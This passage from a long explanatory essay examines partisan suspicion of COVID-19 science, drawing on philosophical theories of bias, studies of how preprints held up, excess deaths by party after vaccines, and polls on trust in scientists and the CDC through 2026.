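*In Covid's Wake* (2025), which Macedo and Lee wrote for other educated progressives, covers many of these episodes. It argues that scientists, journalists and universities overstated the evidence for restrictions and treated disagreement as a moral failing. In Undark's *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025), Macedo says the book grew out of his concern that the parties' loathing for each other had degraded debate even among academics.

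Critics begin with the plans that governments and health agencies made before 2020. In 2019 the WHO rated the evidence for nearly all non-pharmaceutical measures against pandemic influenza as very weak, and advised against closing borders or quarantining people who had only been exposed. A Johns Hopkins report that year warned that political leaders might impose restrictions to seem in control. In January 2020 Fauci doubted that American cities could be shut down, or that doing so would have much effect. By March officials were presenting lockdowns as what the science required.

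This is a fair criticism of how officials described the evidence, but the reversal was less complete than it sounds. The same WHO report supported a range of measures in a severe pandemic, including masks and some closures. O'Connor and Weatherall argue that the older advice also seemed out of date by March, because hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed while infections in Wuhan had fallen after a lockdown. That evidence was uncertain, but almost all of it supported the same conclusion.

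Macedo and Lee give strong examples of how dissent was treated. YouTube removed a video of John Ioannidis criticizing lockdowns in May 2020. Late that year Steven Goodman, a Stanford epidemiologist, told *The Washington Post* that debate among scientists was healthy, but that "if conducted in public the rules change," since it might confuse people. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), Macedo also points to a 2023 medical journal article on misinformation spread by doctors. The article classified as misinformation three claims that were at least arguable by then: that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, that masking children could harm them, and that infection contributes to herd immunity.

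They are less careful about what the restrictions achieved. They find that Democratic and Republican states had almost the same death rates by April 2021, despite a year of different policies. Republican states did worse only after vaccines became available, with nearly 30% more deaths per person by January 2023. In their main *Boston Review* essay, they conclude that stricter policies appear "not to have saved lives." When critics objected, they replied that they had never claimed the measures accomplished nothing, only that their benefits were unproven. Their data support only the weaker claim. The virus crossed state borders, people changed their behavior without orders, and the states differed in many other ways, so a real benefit could easily fail to show up in this comparison.

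A 2023 study in *The Lancet*, which Macedo and Lee cite, found that restrictions were associated with fewer infections, though not with fewer deaths. Its lead author, Thomas Bollyky, has complained about their interpretation, because the restrictions were meant to reduce infections. Gaffney argues that if reduced contact stopped influenza, which almost vanished in the first year of the pandemic, it must have slowed the coronavirus too. Macedo and Lee answer that one virus may have crowded out the other, or that measures strong enough for flu were too weak for a more contagious disease. A letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics, Policy, and Public Health* estimates that control measures could have averted 300,000 American deaths before vaccines became widely available.

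Official inquiries have not settled the matter. Macedo and Lee quote a 2023 report, commissioned by Scotland's COVID-19 inquiry, that found little or no evidence for lockdowns and mask mandates, either in 2020 or since. The report is one expert's work, not the inquiry's verdict. The UK-wide inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the government had acted too late. It cited modeling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, but it also thought that earlier voluntary measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

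Parmet, a public health lawyer, concedes more than most critics. She calls the early statements against masks clear errors and is troubled by Collins and Fauci's efforts to quell debate over the declaration. She mainly objects that Macedo and Lee blame academics for decisions that governors made. Twenty-six governors were Republicans, and by the summer of 2020 most governors were closer to the declaration's position than to its critics'. She also thinks Macedo and Lee neglect how conservative politicians and media influenced the other side. If people would not wear masks, officials who might have preferred masks to closures had fewer options.

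Both sides have something at stake. Parmet helped write a March 2020 letter that the book criticizes. In *Restoring Trust in Public Health*, Lee and Macedo (2024) urged Trump to appoint Bhattacharya to run the NIH. Their *Boston Review* essay originally quoted a former Twitter executive as saying that the FBI had demanded the removal of posts, when he had disputed that claim. They corrected the error, which had favored their argument. Motivated reasoning would tend to produce errors in that direction, but carelessness would also do so half the time.

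At a public event in 2023, Collins said that public health officials had attached "infinite value" to saving a life and none to whether their advice disrupted people's lives or kept children out of school. Critics treat this remark as a confession. Collins told the House committee that he had been describing March and April 2020, when hospitals were storing bodies in trucks, and that other parts of government were responsible for schools and the economy. Fauci saw his own role the same way. This division of labor is defensible, but it works only if the public understands that health officials' advice doesn't weigh the effects on schools and the economy, and telling people to "follow the science" suggested that it did.

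### How motives enter research

Scientists' wishes can influence their results even when they don't lie. In *Bias in Science* (2021), the philosopher Joshua May describes how motivated reasoning can affect each stage of a study, often without the researcher noticing.

Political influence can begin with the choice of research question. For decades, researchers on divorce looked only for harm to children, so they could not have found any benefit. Lee and Macedo similarly ask why federal agencies did not start antibody surveys in March 2020, or commission good studies of masks and school closures. The NIH announced an antibody survey on April 10, a week after the Santa Clara team collected its samples. The lack of rigorous trials of masks and school policies is harder to excuse, although a trial that kept randomly chosen schools closed would have been difficult to run.

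Bias can also enter during the analysis, when researchers decide which measurements to use, which participants to exclude and when to stop collecting data. The Santa Clara team made choices of this sort when it weighted its results. In one anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 91% admitted to at least one questionable practice, such as reporting only the studies that had worked. Such practices also occur in subjects without obvious political content. Among more than 800 ecologists and evolutionary biologists, 64% had left out results that were not statistically significant, and 51% had presented an unexpected finding as though they had predicted it.

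Researchers and journals then decide what to publish. May describes a review of large trials of heart disease treatments. Before 2000, 57% of the trials reported that the treatment worked. After 2000, when researchers had to publicly register their plans before collecting data, only 8% did. Other things may also have changed, but the size of the drop suggests that earlier researchers had often measured several outcomes and reported the one that came out best.

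May thinks that political ideology is a weaker and less common motive in science than money, career and reputation. That fits the Surgisphere affair, in which a striking result about a widely discussed drug offered its authors prestige whether or not it favored the drug. It fits the private reaction to the Great Barrington Declaration less well. A researcher's politics are only one of the motives that might have affected the work, and often not the strongest.

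The RECOVERY trial shows how researchers can limit the influence of their own motives. Its organizers decided in advance to count deaths within 28 days, and they randomly chose which patients received hydroxychloroquine. Some of the doctors involved may have hoped that the drug would work, and others that Trump would be wrong, but neither group had much opportunity to influence the result.

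## When is suspicion of a scientific result a bias?

Suspicion of a scientific result is a bias if it departs systematically from what a person's evidence supports. A person can dislike a result, or turn out to be wrong about it, without being biased. For example, a restaurant owner desperate to reopen in May 2020 could have had good grounds for doubting a frightening forecast. Supporters of the lockdown could also have been biased, as when a nurse who wanted it to continue doubted the Santa Clara survey for bad reasons.

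This definition adapts one by the philosopher Thomas Kelly. In *Bias* (2024), a review of Kelly's book of the same name, Kishore quotes him as saying that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness." The norm for a referee is impartiality, and the norm for someone forming a belief is to fit it to the evidence. Kelly also treats truth as a norm, which would make people biased whenever their evidence consistently misled them. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects in *Bias* that people who once thought the sun went around the earth were wrong but not biased, because they believed what they had reason to believe. That objection seems right for 2020 too, since an American who accepted the official advice against masks in February made a reasonable mistake.

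Not every systematic mistake is a bias either. The same reviewer imagines a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and makes the same wrong call against both teams. He is incompetent but favors neither team. The same is true of someone who simply mistakes confirmed cases for infections. Suspicion is biased when its errors favor one kind of conclusion. Trust can be biased too, if someone accepts every alarming study or every reassuring one without much thought.

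People are poor judges of their own bias. According to Kishore, Kelly argues that people who introspect usually find no bias in themselves, and that each side in a long dispute can reasonably see the other as biased. A useful test for bias therefore cannot depend on how sincere a doubter feels, or on both sides first agreeing about the virus.

### Symmetry, responsiveness and calibration

The symmetry test is to ask whether a person would doubt the same method if it had produced the opposite result. It follows from the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, so the cases have to be alike in the ways that matter. They may not be, because people can reasonably find one result less plausible than another, and some flaws push results in a known direction, as self-selection may have done in Santa Clara. The test therefore works best on specific complaints about method. A reader who says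 that 401 blood samples are too few to establish a test kit's accuracy should say so whether the survey found many infections or few.

Treating every study the same way is not enough, because a person who dismisses them all does that too. Impartial treatment can still be bad. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Vince Lombardi, a football coach who, according to one of his players, treated everyone the same, like dogs.

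The responsiveness test is whether doubt shrinks when someone repairs the defect. When the Santa Clara team added nearly 3,000 samples to their record of the kit's accuracy, a critic who had objected only to the small number of samples should have become less doubtful. A critic who had objected to recruiting through Facebook had no reason to change his mind, because the team could not repair that. It is a bad sign if a critic whose objection is answered switches to another and remains just as doubtful. But a study can have several flaws, so the test is fairest when critics say in advance what would satisfy them. The test also applies to trust, which should shrink when a defect comes to light.

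Calibration concerns a person's record over many results. If her suspicion is reliable, the findings she doubts should fail more often than those she accepts. This is the most demanding test because it requires a long list of judgments and a way to find out later which results were sound. It can show that a habit of doubt is useless even if each doubt sounded reasonable at the time.

### Suspicion as denial

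In June 2020 Anthony Fauci blamed the country's poor response to the virus partly on an American "anti-science bias," which he found "inconceivable" because "science is truth." The philosopher Adrian Bardon replied in Scientific American's *Coronavirus Responses Highlight How Humans Have Evolved to Dismiss Facts* that the bias was unsurprising. He argues that people's sense of who they are depends on the groups they belong to, so they react defensively to information that threatens a group's worldview. If leaders they trust have told them the crisis is overblown, a scientific consensus to the contrary can feel like a personal attack. Bardon thinks facts do little to change such people's minds because facts were not the reason for their denial.

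Bardon accuses liberals as well as conservatives, citing studies in which liberals were less likely to accept an expert consensus that nuclear waste can be stored safely. His main evidence that denial does not come from ignorance is that Americans who know more about science and politics disagree more about climate change.

That evidence applies poorly to the pandemic. Numeracy did not make people more partisan in the COVID-19 table experiment, and in New Hampshire the most educated partisans disagreed least. Bardon's account also predicts that people will fail the responsiveness test, but many passed a simple version of it. In the experiment by Rothwell and colleagues, for example, many people in both parties changed their opinions after reading one fact. Bardon may still be right about a committed minority, such as some of the skeptics in the Facebook groups.

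Fauci's remark that science is truth has a different problem. It makes doubting a scientist an error by definition, which leaves nothing to test. But scientists' statements in 2020 ranged from well-established findings to guesses, and Fauci had himself reversed his advice on masks two months earlier. He may well have been right about the people he criticized, who were ignoring advice on masks and distancing, but he could not have shown it by pointing out that the advice came from scientists.

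The economist Scott Sumner made the opposite case on Econlib in January 2021. He warned against blindly accepting what scientists say, and quoted the geneticist Razib Khan, who thought experts had been much less certain about the virus than they let the public believe. Sumner still mostly defers to scientists on factual questions, but not on policy, since knowing how well a vaccine works does not make someone good at deciding how to distribute it.

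Sumner also checked whether the experts were consistent. Many had objected to "first doses first," a proposal to vaccinate as many people as possible right away and leave second doses for later. When the incoming Biden administration adopted what looked like a version of it, hardly anyone complained. Following the economist Tyler Cowen, he took this as a sign that experts favor whatever policy is already in place. A reader commented on the article that the new plan only stopped officials from holding back half the supply, and that people would still get their second shot at about the right time. If so, the experts had judged two different plans differently, and their silence is weak evidence of bias.

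Sumner also offers a simpler warning sign. Nearly everyone who claimed that the 2020 election had been stolen supported Trump, although a person's vote should have no bearing on whether fraud took place. This pattern suggests that something other than the evidence influenced their beliefs. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, thinks partisan motives are real and strong, but he cautions against inferring a motive from such a pattern, because supporters of different parties also hear different information and trust different people.

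### Suspicion as a judgment about whom to trust

Almost nobody can check an epidemic model personally, so most suspicion is about the people who made it. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that such suspicion can be reasonable even when it leads people to badly mistaken conclusions. In *Due deference to denialism*, Levy (2017) describes how people filter what others tell them by whether the speaker seems competent, which protects them from fools, and benevolent toward them, which protects them from exploitation. Children begin to do this very young. Adults often take shared politics or religion as a sign of benevolence, since people who share their values are likely to want the same things.

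People trust sources who seem both knowledgeable and friendly, but this filter goes wrong when a scientific question becomes political. Once a finding is associated with the left, a scientist who states it appears to be taking sides, and conservatives may conclude that she does not have their interests at heart and turn to someone else. Liberals choose whom to trust in the same way, but on climate change the people they trust have got their views, directly or indirectly, from a large community of experts. Levy calls liberals "epistemically luckier" and stresses that they could lose that luck. The Midwestern Democrats who lost trust in the CDC in 2020 may have been starting to lose it.

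On Levy's account, a person can reason well and still hold a badly supported belief because of links in the chain that she cannot see. By the definition used here, she is mistaken but not biased. This defense is strongest when she distrusts a source for reasons unrelated to the result, and weaker when the result itself makes the scientist seem hostile. In that case, she would have trusted the same scientist if the finding had gone the other way, so she fails the symmetry test. Like Paul in the earlier example, she could still argue that a biased team would have reported this result whatever the truth was. But then she needs some evidence that the team is biased, and her opponents' approval of the result is not much evidence.

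Levy does not think distrust of experts is usually a good guide to the truth. He thinks science works because it makes groups of people with different biases criticize one another. In a standard logic puzzle about turning over cards, about 10% of people find the right answer alone, but about 70% do after discussing it in groups. People tend to underestimate this advantage and overrate their own reasoning. This is a strong argument for deferring to a consensus that has survived years of criticism, but a much weaker one for deferring to a days-old preprint that other scientists have barely begun to criticize. In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), Levy writes that his view has changed a great deal since this article, but he still traces many bad beliefs to rational deference, according to *Boek Review Bad Beliefs*.

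Lepoutre (2020), in *Democratic group cognition*, defends suspicion in another way. Evidence rarely settles a scientific question completely, so scientists have to decide how much is enough to assert a claim. That decision depends partly on how bad it would be to wrongly accept or wrongly reject the claim, which is a question of values. A listener with different values therefore has some reason to doubt that the scientist's standard of evidence was high enough.

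An invented case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an epidemiologist has to decide whether to announce that a school is unsafe. If she wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible, she should make the announcement when the probability of danger is above this threshold:

threshold = harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed danger)

If an expert thinks a missed outbreak is four times as bad as a needless closure, she should call a school unsafe once the probability of an outbreak exceeds 1/5, or 20%. A father who thinks the two are equally bad has a threshold of 50%. When she announces that the school is unsafe, he learns only that she puts the probability above 20%, not whether she puts it above 50%. He can accept her honesty and her arithmetic and still reasonably disagree with her conclusion. If she tells him the probability instead, he can apply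 his own threshold. Collins's remark about the "infinite value" of saving a life describes the extreme case, where the threshold is zero and any risk justifies a closure.

Lepoutre sets three conditions for doubt about a scientist's values to be justified overall. The scientist's values must have had more than a trivial influence, they must really differ from the listener's, and the listener's own values must not be deeply misguided. He thinks doubt about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change often fails the first condition, because the panel demands so much evidence that its members' values can have little influence. Pandemic advice in the spring of 2020 rested on far less evidence, so doubt was easier to justify. People often misjudge the second condition by assuming that all scientists are liberals. The third is hard to apply in a political argument, since each side tends to think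 the other's values are misguided.

Even when all three conditions hold, the father has a reason to ask for more evidence, not to believe that the school is safe. The argument also applies more to verdicts such as "It is too soon to reopen," which depend on a threshold, than to measurements such as a count of positive tests.

### Distrusters who cited research

A survey in seven European countries suggests how selective distrust can be. For *Outsciencing the scientists* (Heyerdahl, Borzykh and colleagues, 2023), a polling firm questioned 1,000 people each in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Ukraine in December 2020, just after the first news of an effective vaccine. The researchers asked people whether scientists studying COVID-19 in their country were competent, honest and working in the public's interest.

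As in the United States, trust followed politics to some extent. The odds of trusting scientists were 59% higher for left-wing voters than for right-wing voters, after the researchers accounted for age, education and other differences. The odds were 57% lower for people who believed that someone had released the virus deliberately. People who trusted scientists were much more willing to be vaccinated, but not detectably more willing to take paracetamol, a common painkiller. Those who distrusted scientists were evidently not rejecting medicine in general.

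Respondents could also explain their answers in their own words. Of those who cited existing research to support their views, 201 distrusted scientists and 200 trusted them. More distrusters than trusters asked for further research (147 to 114). The few scientists whom respondents praised by name had all challenged the mainstream view. Some distrusters admired Didier Raoult, a French doctor who promoted hydroxychloroquine, or Franco Trinca, an Italian who campaigned for "free choice" on vaccines.

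Heyerdahl and colleagues conclude that many distrusters were trying to "outscience" the scientists rather than simply rejecting evidence. However, citing research is a weak sign of good reasoning, because people can choose which research to cite. Someone who wanted more data on vaccines that companies had tested in tens of thousands of volunteers, but accepted hydroxychloroquine on Raoult's word, would fail the symmetry test badly. The researchers do not report whether the same people did both. They acknowledge that some respondents may have asked for more evidence to set a standard that no study could meet. A follow-up survey could have tested responsiveness by asking the same people again once millions had been vaccinated.

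The survey is also an imperfect test of Levy's theory. Many respondents wrote that scientists served governments or drug companies, which fits his claim that people look for benevolence as well as competence. But the researchers combined competence, honesty and public interest into one measure of trust, so their main results do not show which of the three qualities distrustful respondents thought scientists lacked. The sample left out everyone over 65, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to explain themselves.

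### Being right for a bad reason

A person can also trust science in a biased way. *Skepticism Motivated*, by the philosophers Carter and McKenna, describes an imaginary student, Tim, who blindly accepts whatever opinions the people around him approve of. His family happens to know and value sound climate science, so he correctly believes that humans are warming the planet. In a household of climate skeptics, the same habit would have led him to deny it.

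Carter and McKenna argue that Tim's belief is unjustified, although it is true and he has heard good evidence for it. He accepts the evidence because his family approves of it, not because it is good. They compare him with Rae, who trusts only French mapmakers. She ignores evidence in an Italian's work, then accepts the same evidence from a Frenchman. She ends up with good evidence for her belief, but only because of the mapmaker's nationality, which is irrelevant.

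Everyone must defer to people who know more than they do, and one could object that Tim is only doing the same. The two philosophers reply that his reason for deferring matters. It makes sense to follow people because they are likely to be right, but sharing their values is no reason to think they are right about facts. The philosophers point out that deferring to people because of shared values leads both the left and the right into error. In one American survey, only 20% of people on the left and 37% on the right thought most scientists agree that nuclear waste can be buried safely, although the National Academy of Sciences had reported a consensus that it can.

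Others disagree about shared values. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (*Social Epistemology*, 2024) defends partisan trust, explaining it as an inference that members of one's own party are more likely to be right. Levy would add that Tim's belief is well supported because his family's views trace back to real experts. The disagreement is partly about what justification is, since Levy looks at whom the trust ultimately rests on, while Carter and McKenna look at how the believer maintains that trust.

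Tim does well on the calibration test as long as he stays in his family, but he fails the symmetry test. Many people who "followed the science" in 2020 may have been in his position. A Democrat who wore a mask only because her friends did was right about masks, but the same habit would have made her wrong if her friends had been wrong. It is less clear that Tim is engaged in motivated reasoning, since he might simply trust the people who raised him and have no wish to believe anything in particular. Carter and McKenna accept that their examples are highly simplified and do not claim to have proved that ordinary political beliefs are unjustified.

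All of these philosophers assume that people want their beliefs to follow the evidence. The psychologists Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, review experiments in which many people openly rejected that standard. In one, participants read about a groom whose evidence suggested a 70% chance of divorce. They judged him more justified in believing the chance was zero than in believing it was 70%. In another, participants thought a man whose wife was probably dying should be more hopeful about her recovery than the doctor's information warranted. They wanted a person deciding whether to start a business to be realistic, but a person who had already started one to be overconfident.

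If people felt the same way about politics, some partisan bias would be deliberate. Someone might think, without embarrassment, that it was disloyal to a struggling town to believe its restaurants were dangerous. But the examples mostly concern loyalty to a particular person, or confidence that might help bring about what the believer hopes for. A groom's faith in his marriage may help it last, but optimism can't lower a virus's fatality rate. Participants also tended to say that the groom had better evidence when he believed what they approved of, so they may not have noticed how far they were departing from the evidence. Cusimano and Lombrozo report that people who value open-mindedness and attention to contrary evidence tend to make more accurate predictions, including about world events.

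A bias is still a bias when the person who has it endorses it. Someone who refuses on principle to believe bad things about a friend isn't following the evidence, though that may be the right way to treat a friend. This defense is hard to extend to judgments about an infectious disease, because a mistake can also harm other people.

### A hundred findings

A hypothetical example shows when suspicion helps readers avoid errors. Suppose newspapers report 100 scientific findings, of which 70 are sound and 30 are not. Readers cannot tell which are which, and they make an error whenever they accept an unsound finding or reject a sound one.

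| Reader's habit | Unsound findings accepted | Sound findings rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Rejects the half that her party dislikes | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Rejects 60% of unsound and 10% of sound findings | 12 | 7 | 19 |

If a party's dislikes are unrelated to whether findings are sound, the partisan reader does worse than someone who believes everything. She catches 15 unsound findings and could cite each as proof that her suspicion was justified, but she catches them only because she rejects so much. Of the 50 findings she rejects, 30% are unsound, the same share as among the 50 she accepts, so her suspicion does not help her tell sound findings from unsound ones. The discerning reader in the last row rejects only 25 findings, of which 18, or 72%, are unsound. Of the 75 she accepts, 16% are unsound.

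If 70 of every 100 findings are sound, suspicion reduces errors only when a reader is more than 2.3 times (70/30) as likely to reject an unsound finding as a sound one. Partisan suspicion could pass that threshold if scientists really did distort results that hurt one party.

The numbers also depend on how much harm each error does. If accepting an unsound finding does three times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, trusting everything causes 90 units of harm and rejecting everything causes 70. The partisan reader's habit causes 80 and the discerning reader's 43. Someone who has a lot to lose from false findings can therefore be right to reject more findings, as Lepoutre argues, but being able to tell good findings from bad still helps far more.

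### How well pandemic papers held up

The simple rule of doubting anything that had not been peer reviewed would have excluded a great deal of the COVID-19 research available to readers in 2020. *Forecasting the publication and citation outcomes of COVID-19 preprints* estimates that scientists posted 40% to 50% of COVID-19 papers as preprints before submitting them to a journal.

The rule of rejecting preprints would have done little good for randomized trials. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 152 trials that appeared as preprints in 2021. Journals later published 119 of them. The methods, results or conclusions differed between the two versions in 65 of these, but the main conclusion changed in only two. A reader who rejected all 119 preprints to avoid those two would have missed 117 whose main conclusions stayed the same.

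Early studies of treatments changed more between versions. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* covers 139 studies that appeared either as successive preprints or as a preprint and an article. The conclusion in the summary changed in 24% of them, and the results changed substantially in 21%. The 24% figure is much higher than the one for the 2021 trials partly because these studies were not all randomized trials and the researchers counted any change to the summary's conclusion. The speed of COVID-19 research may also have contributed. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* cites another study, in which conclusions differed between preprint and article for 17.2% of COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of papers on other subjects, though mostly in small ways.

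Some preprints never reached a journal. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* reports that, of 1,399 preprints that appeared in September 2020 on medRxiv, the main server for medical preprints, 77% had been published within two years. The remaining 23% may include the worst papers, but researchers also abandon sound work when they run out of time or interest.

Agreement between a preprint and an article does not prove that either is correct. The Surgisphere papers had passed peer review, and the Santa Clara team kept their general conclusion through every version. Outsiders often could not check the results themselves. Collins and Alexander (2022), in *Reproducibility of COVID-19 pre-prints*, searched papers on three servers for shared data or code and found no sign of either in 67% to 79% of them. Unshared data is a better reason for caution than the lack of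 journal publication, because critics could use the data to look for errors.

Retractions are too rare to be much help in estimating how many findings are unsound. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, has listed several hundred on COVID-19. By one count, PubMed, the main index of medical research, already held nearly 170,000 papers on the disease, so the retraction rate is a fraction of 1%. Journals are slow to retract papers and seldom do so for ordinary mistakes, so the rate of unsound findings must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

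These studies give a rough idea of how far a reader could trust a new paper, and a good reason to trust randomized trials more than hasty early studies. But none of them sorted papers by which party disliked the results, so they cannot show whether the findings that Republicans or Democrats doubted in 2020 failed more often than the ones they accepted. A full test of whether partisan suspicion was well calibrated would need that comparison.

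### Deaths by party, before and after vaccines

The clearest evidence of the harm from misplaced suspicion comes from Florida and Ohio. In a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz of Yale University matched voter registrations to death records. They calculated how far deaths among each party's voters exceeded the number expected from earlier years, adjusting for age and county.

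Before vaccines were available to all adults, the excess death rate was 0.9 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance. From May 2021 to the end of the year, it was 7.7 points higher among Republicans, or 43% higher than the Democratic rate. The gap was wider in counties where fewer people had been vaccinated.

Suspicion may have done harm in 2020 that the researchers' comparison of Republicans with Democrats in the same counties did not show. Masks and distancing protect other people as well as those who adopt them. If a careless person infected a careful neighbor who then died, the death could have counted toward either party's total. A vaccine mainly protects the person who receives it, so the consequences of refusing one are easier to see in this kind of comparison.

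Wallace and his colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what each person had died of, and the two parties' voters may have differed in other ways. But most of those differences already existed in 2020, when there was no such gap in excess death rates, so vaccination is the most likely explanation. A well-calibrated skeptic would have doubted the vaccines less than the six-foot rule, because the vaccines had been tested in large randomized trials and the evidence for them was much stronger than the evidence for most of the restrictions debated the year before.

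## What changes people's trust in scientists, and can unwarranted suspicion be reduced?

Researchers have found several things that lower people's trust in scientists, but few that reliably raise it. Reducing only unwarranted suspicion would require people to get better at telling sound findings from unsound ones, and researchers have seldom tested whether people can do this.

### Where trust stands

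Republicans' confidence in scientists fell during the pandemic and has not recovered. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, a Pew Research Center report, track how many Americans are at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest. Among Republicans, the share was 82% in January 2019 and 85% in April 2020. It fell to 77% that November and 63% by December 2021, and was 65% in October 2025. Among Democrats, it was 91% in April 2020 and 90% in October 2025. The gap between the parties grew from 6 points to 25 between those two dates, almost entirely because Republicans' confidence fell.

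The share of Americans who trust the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% in March 2025 to 50% a year later, according to *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. Trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats but rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans.

KFF, a health-policy research group, asks a narrower question: whether people trust the CDC for reliable information on vaccines. The table combines the Pew and Harvard figures with KFF results reported by CIDRAP (*Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*), the Washington Examiner (*RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*) and TechTarget.

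| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in scientists (Pew) | April 2020 | 91% | 85% |
| | October 2024 | 88% | 66% |
| | October 2025 | 90% | 65% |
| Trust in the CDC's health advice (Harvard) | March 2025 | 92% | 63% |
| | March 2026 | 34% | 67% |
| Trust in the CDC on vaccines (KFF) | September 2023 | 88% | 40% |
| | April 2025 | about 70% | about 51% |
| | January 2026 | 55% | 43% |

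### Does the gap follow who runs the agencies?

Trust in the CDC largely depends on which party holds the presidency, but trust in scientists in general does not. Trump returned to office in January 2025, between the last two Pew surveys, and neither party's confidence in scientists changed by more than two points. Republican confidence fell 22 points in 2020 and 2021, but eight of those points were lost by November 2020, when Trump was still president, so dislike of a Democratic administration cannot explain that part of the fall.

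People evidently distinguish between scientists and the agencies that employ some of them. In the 2026 Harvard poll, 78% trusted health recommendations from university scientists and researchers, compared with 50% for the CDC. Opinions about the country's scientific standing changed with the government. The share of Democrats who thought the United States was losing ground in science rose from 37% in 2023 to 65% in 2025, while the share of Republicans fell from 44% to 32%.

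The CDC's conduct changed along with its leadership, so the reversal in trust may not be due only to party loyalty. In June 2025 the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. The agency later recommended vaccinating all children against 11 diseases, down from 17. These changes gave people who had good reason to trust the old advice a reason to trust the new advice less, whoever was president. In the Harvard poll, Democrats' trust was still 92% nearly two months after Trump took office. KFF found an earlier drop, perhaps because it asked about vaccines, which Kennedy had long criticized.

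Party loyalty also explains Republicans' answers poorly. In KFF's polls, their trust rose by about 11 points after the change of government, then fell most of the way back. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* reports that in another poll, trust in federal advice on childhood vaccines fell among Republicans too, from 69% in June 2025 to 63% the following March. Someone who trusted the agency only because their party ran it should not have become more doubtful over those months.

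Still, Democrats and Republicans reacted very differently to the same decisions. Party loyalty may explain this, or people may have judged the CDC by whether it agreed with what they already thought about vaccines. In the Harvard poll, 65% of Republicans supported a shorter childhood vaccine schedule, compared with 18% of Democrats. As with Maria and Paul, polls cannot distinguish between these explanations.

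Some of the decline in trust may have little to do with science. *The surprising truth about trust in science*, a feature in *Nature*, cites research that attributes the recent drop in the United States to a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. It also reports that more than 80% of Americans have had at least some confidence in the scientific community for the past 50 years. But the share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022.

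Britain now has a similar divide, although British conservatives saw as much risk from the virus as anyone else in March 2020. Duffy, Cohen and Morini (2026) found in *Trust in scientists* that 63% of British adults had high trust in scientists. But only 32% of people who support Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, felt that scientists were on their side, compared with 71% of Green supporters. The gap was wider for climate scientists, whom 19% of Reform supporters and 84% of Green supporters trusted highly, according to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* (2026).

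Duffy and his colleagues conclude that trust depends less on whether people think scientists are expert than on whether they think scientists side with people like them. This supports Neil Levy's claim that people look for benevolence as well as competence. But the finding is a correlation. A driver who resents a petrol tax, for example, may decide that climate scientists are against him because he dislikes their findings.

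### More trust is not better judgment

The partisan reader in the earlier example rejected 50 of 100 findings without regard to their quality and made 50 errors. Suppose a campaign persuades her to reject only 20, still without regard to quality. If 70 of the 100 findings are sound, she now accepts 24 unsound ones and rejects 14 sound ones, which makes 38 errors. She does better, but only because most of the findings are sound. If only 30 were sound, the same campaign would raise her errors from 50 to 62.

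A simple measure of discrimination, the ability to tell sound findings from unsound ones, is:

discrimination = share of sound findings accepted − share of unsound findings accepted

Her score stays at zero after the campaign, because she goes from accepting half of both the sound and the unsound findings to accepting 80% of each. The discerning reader, who accepted 90% of the sound findings and 40% of the unsound ones, scores 50 points. To detect an improvement in discernment, an experimenter has to show people both good and bad evidence. Yu and Opfer came close in their experiment with shaded lines. The right answer varied, so their participants could not have scored higher just by becoming more trusting. Experiments on trust rarely vary the right answer in this way.

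### Criticism of the models

In May and June 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans to test how political criticism and scientific uncertainty affected support for pandemic models. Some participants read that "some Democratic Governors have questioned the accuracy" of the models, and others read the same about Republican governors. Dolan (2020) reports in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* that the Democrats' criticism reduced support for science, while the Republicans' had little negative effect.

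Real statements had similar effects. Support for using the models fell by 13% after participants read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, New York's Democratic governor, played down the forecasts. Kriner suggests that people learn little from Republican criticism of the models because they already expect it.

People who followed Bayes' rule would respond this way. In an invented example, a Democratic governor criticizes a bad model 40% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, while a Republican governor criticizes a bad one 80% of the time and a good one 70%. The Democrat's criticism is then 4 times as likely when the model is bad as when it is good, and the Republican's is about 1.1 times as likely. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being bad should raise that to 80% after hearing the Democrat's criticism, but only to 53% after hearing the Republican's.

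Other reactions are harder to justify. Cuomo's remark also reduced support for science in general, even though one governor's doubts about some forecasts are very weak evidence about it. Democratic participants supported the models more after reading that Republican governors had questioned them. That would make sense only if they thought Republicans were more likely to attack good models than bad ones.

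Kreps and Kriner also varied how the models were presented. Messages that presented a grim outcome as certain were more persuasive than those that acknowledged nuance and uncertainty. But learning that scientists had reversed a projection could cancel such gains or even leave trust lower. Kriner therefore warned that catastrophic messages may rally the public for a while but do harm later.

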